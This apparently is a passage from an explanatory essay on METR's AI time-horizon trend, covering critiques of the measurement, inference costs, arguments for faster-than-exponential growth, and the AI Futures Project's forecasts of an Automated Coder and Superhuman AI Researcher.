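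METR's own staff also guessed too low. In late 2025, when the best published time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, an employee informally polled colleagues about what it would be at the end of 2026. Twelve people gave an average probability of 68% that it would pass 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would pass 32. This implies a median of a little over 20 hours, which one commenter thought was far above the trend. The outcome was about 40 hours, which the staff had considered unlikely but far from impossible. They also gave only about a 60% chance that METR would be able to report a comparable figure.

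Some forecasts instead overestimated progress. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, assumed that growth would keep speeding up. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, compared its numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened and found progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026, with more data, the two writers put the pace closer to 75%. Their grade covers many measures besides time horizons. So far, the results have been between a continuation of the 2019–2025 trend and the scenario's steady acceleration.

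### Does the method produce a straight line by itself?

*How to game the METR plot*, published in December 2025, argues that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from METR's choice of a logistic curve. The author fixed the steepness of the curve at 0.7 and recovered the trend from each model's overall success rate alone, without using which tasks it had passed. If the overall score contains nearly all the information, the time horizon may add little to it.

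METR's tasks run from one second to 30 hours, a range of about 17 doublings. If they were spread evenly across those doublings, a model that could do tasks twice as long would pass about 6% more of the suite. Gregory Lewis, who has argued that no measure of AI capability has equal units, found roughly this relationship in METR's results. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* gives overall scores of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Opus 4.5. These scores would look like modest progress on a plot, but Opus 4.5's time horizon was about three times o3's.

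A METR employee replied that the logistic curve is not responsible for the exponential trend. Replacing it with a crude straight-line fit still gave exponential growth, though with very wide margins of error. Another commenter estimated each model's success rate separately at every task length, without a fixed formula, and found a similar trend. The employee attributed the trend to the tasks being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' overall scores rising at a fairly steady rate. The post's author came to accept that the choice of curve probably didn't matter.

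The steady rise in scores comes from the models and isn't guaranteed by METR's method. If new models had stopped passing more tasks, the line would have gone flat. The spacing of the tasks doesn't create the trend either. Adding fifty more ten-minute tasks would change how fast the overall score rises, but a model's curve would still cross 50% at about the same number of hours. Still, the objection shows that the chart and a plot of plain scores contain much the same evidence, so neither independently confirms the other.

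### Do developers train for the test?

The same post makes a stronger argument, that training on similar tasks could raise a model's measured time horizon. METR has published short descriptions of its HCAST tasks, and many of those in the one-to-four-hour range are cybersecurity contests or machine learning exercises. A company could generate similar exercises or buy them from a contractor. Because only 14 tasks cover that range, passing one or two more raises the time horizon noticeably. Companies would have reason to do this even if they weren't trying to influence METR's chart, because they want models that are good at this work.

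Claude 3.7 Sonnet may show the opposite effect. It passed about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but none lasting two to four, so the fitted curve crossed 50% at 59 minutes. The longer group had only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests. The author suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model for cybersecurity because of the danger of misuse, which would mean the estimate partly reflected a safety decision.

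METR keeps most of its tasks private, which prevents companies from training on the exact problems but not on similar ones. Time horizons have also grown at comparable rates on many benchmarks that METR didn't write, including contest mathematics and science questions. This is a better reason to doubt that the trend comes from companies practicing for one small group of tasks. But the trend could still depend on training with checkable answers, because companies train on mathematics and science problems that have them. The trend is therefore a reasonable guide to work that developers are trying to automate and can score easily, and a much weaker guide to other work.

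### Is the growth bought with higher spending?

An AI company can improve results by training a better model or by letting a model use more computation on each task. The philosopher Toby Ord, who proposed the half-life model, has argued that recent gains came mainly from the second method, called inference scaling. If so, growth could slow once agents become too expensive to run for longer. Spending can rise quickly from a low level, but there is little reason to pay an agent more than a person would charge for the same work.

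A model's time horizon can depend heavily on how many tokens it is allowed to use. In Lyptus Research's cybersecurity tests, raising the token limit fivefold lengthened GPT-5.3-Codex's time horizon by 1.8 doublings, or about six months of growth at the current rate. On METR's tasks, however, quadrupling Opus 4.5's token limit made almost no difference.

The best evidence against spending as the main cause of the trend comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which found cybersecurity time horizons doubling every 4.7 months even though every model had the same token limit. But the same token limit doesn't mean the same cost, because a newer model may cost more per token.

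Making good use of a large token budget is also an ability. GPT-2 could not have built a web application with any number of tokens, and many later models stop improving well before they reach their token limit. Some of the progress that appears to come from larger budgets is therefore a real gain in ability that shows only when a model has enough tokens.

The cost argument would matter most if costs grew faster than time horizons. At the salary Kwa and colleagues used, an engineer costs about $5,700 for a 40-hour task. Suppose an agent costs a tenth as much, and its cost per hour of human work replaced doubles each time its time horizon doubles. The agent would then cost as much as the engineer after 3.3 doublings of its time horizon, or one year at the current rate. If its cost grew only in proportion to task length, it would stay at a tenth of the engineer's pay. Publishing the cost of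 successful runs with each time horizon would show which case is closer to the truth.

A related forecast from early 2026 attributed the fast growth since 2024 to reinforcement learning, which companies could expand rapidly because it had used so little of their computing power. The forecaster expected growth to start slowing in 2026 and return to seven-month doublings in 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of that computing power. The November update shows no clear sign of this slowdown, but the prediction for 2027 could still come true.

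### Does a straight line mean steady progress?

A constant doubling time doesn't necessarily mean that AI is improving at a steady rate, because some doublings may require larger gains in ability than others. Lewis illustrates the problem with METR's corrected time-horizon estimates of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, which were released less than three months apart. If ability were proportional to the time horizon, it would have grown more between these two models than from the first computers to Opus 4.5. He finds it more natural to suppose that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty. A problem that takes a mathematics PhD student an hour might take someone else weeks of study, but few would call the student hundreds of times more able. On this view, exponential growth in time horizons could come from fairly steady growth in ability.

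This argument matters little for forecasting when AI will reach a time horizon of 167 hours, since the forecast doesn't require a unit of ability. It matters more for claims that AI progress accelerated in 2024. According to Lewis, the models' gains began to come mostly from HCAST tasks instead of METR's one-step tasks around that time. Small gains on each step add up over HCAST's longer tasks, so steady improvement in ability would look like a sudden acceleration.

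Some of the growth in 2023 and 2024 was also unusually easy, because the best models' time horizons were growing from 2 to 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises with task length. But time horizons kept doubling about every four months as they grew from one hour to 40 hours, well above that range. The irregularities therefore give little reason to expect slower growth now. If Lewis is right that the one-step tasks made early progress look slow, there is also less reason to treat a seven-month doubling time as normal and expect growth to return to it.

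### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

An AI that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is ever built, the doubling time must shrink along the way. Thomas Kwa thinks this is a good argument that growth will eventually become superexponential, meaning faster than exponential. But the argument can't be used to predict when the change will begin, which could be at a time horizon of a week or of ten years.

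METR's Tom Cunningham has suggested a reason to expect the time horizon to shoot up soon. If the time a large team would need is the better measure of a long task's difficulty, steady improvement in AI would have this effect once tasks last several weeks, because the time one person needs grows much faster than the time a team needs. Cotra wrote in March 2026 that if this was right, the effect should begin around then, which made it very hard to set an upper limit on the time horizon for that year.

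AI could also speed up its own development, and METR's assessment of Anthropic suggested that this was already happening there. If better models shorten the time needed to build the next ones, the doubling time would keep falling.

The measurements don't yet show continuous acceleration. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a particular date. METR also rejected a curve that levels off, because it had seen no slowdown and because small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. Doubling times have fallen since then, but a single increase in the growth rate around 2024, followed by steady growth, would explain the results about as well as continuous acceleration.

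The difference is hard to detect over a few doublings and very large over many. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes r times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

*3.6 × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r) months*

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last (r = 0.9), the 50% time horizon goes from 40 hours to a month in 7.0 months. Without acceleration, it takes 7.4 months. No measurement of time horizons is precise enough to distinguish the two. But with this acceleration, an unlimited number of doublings would take only 36 months in total, so the time horizon would become infinite in late 2029.

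### What would a one-year time horizon mean?

Even a correct extrapolation to time horizons of months or years might reveal little about what AI could do. Kwa calls speculation about such time horizons "fraught", partly because METR never precisely defined the larger set of tasks that its suite represents. Two people could extend the suite to year-long tasks in equally reasonable ways and get quite different trends.

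Most work that takes a person months also involves other people. An employee on a three-year project gets comments from a manager, talks to customers and changes plans. A three-year time horizon could mean that an AI can replace that employee if it receives the same guidance, or that it can finish the project with no guidance. Kwa points out that there is no right interpretation, because METR's suite has no tasks that involve repeated exchanges with a person. Evaluators would have to decide how much help to allow before they could measure such a time horizon.

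Longer time horizons also don't proportionally reduce the need for people. An AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take people longer to fix. Time horizons don't measure how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking results and doing parts of the work themselves, which Kwa says one would need to know to estimate how much AI speeds up research.

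### How the AI Futures Project uses the trend

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has used METR's trend in more detail than most forecasters. Its model predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters choose the time horizon they think such an AI would need, then use METR's trend to estimate the effective compute required to reach it. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

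The time horizon required for an Automated Coder and the rate of growth are both partly matters of judgment, and estimates of both changed in early 2026. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. They had switched to METR's January suite, added three new models, and shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo had also lowered the required 80% time horizon from three years to one because he was so impressed by Opus 4.6.

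A simplified calculation shows how much such choices matter. GPT-6 Astra's 80% time horizon is probably around eight hours, judging by the usual ratio to the 50% figure. Reaching one year of work, about 2,000 hours, would take eight doublings, and reaching three years would take about nine and a half. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months, the dates are:

| Change in each successive doubling | One year of work | Three years of work |
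|---|---|---|
| 10% faster | August 2028 | October 2028 |
| No change | April 2029 | October 2029 |
| 10% slower | April 2030 | May 2031 |

The AI Futures Project's model is more complicated, and its results can vary much more. Kwa noted in January 2026 that changing the parameter for how quickly doublings get easier could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. One of the model's creators replied that the date could be even later, because the model also allows doublings to get harder. With no acceleration and his other settings unchanged, he got 2035, but he thought people shouldn't put much weight on that date.

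By August, the group was less willing to rely on the trend alone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses". It was unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people strongly disagreed about how superexponential the trend would be. The group added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up the companies' own software engineers.

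The forecasters came to prefer extrapolating coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up engineers. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5. The forecasters estimate how long this gain takes to double, then extend the trend to the level they expect from an Automated Coder. This avoids converting time horizons into usefulness, but it requires good measurements of uplift, which METR's trials with programmers have shown are hard to get.

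The group's largest recent change came from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which estimated the speedup without using time horizons. METR estimated that AI progress at the company was about twice its historical pace (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put the speedup due to AI five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

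They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The new forecast depends heavily on METR's partly redacted assessment of one company.
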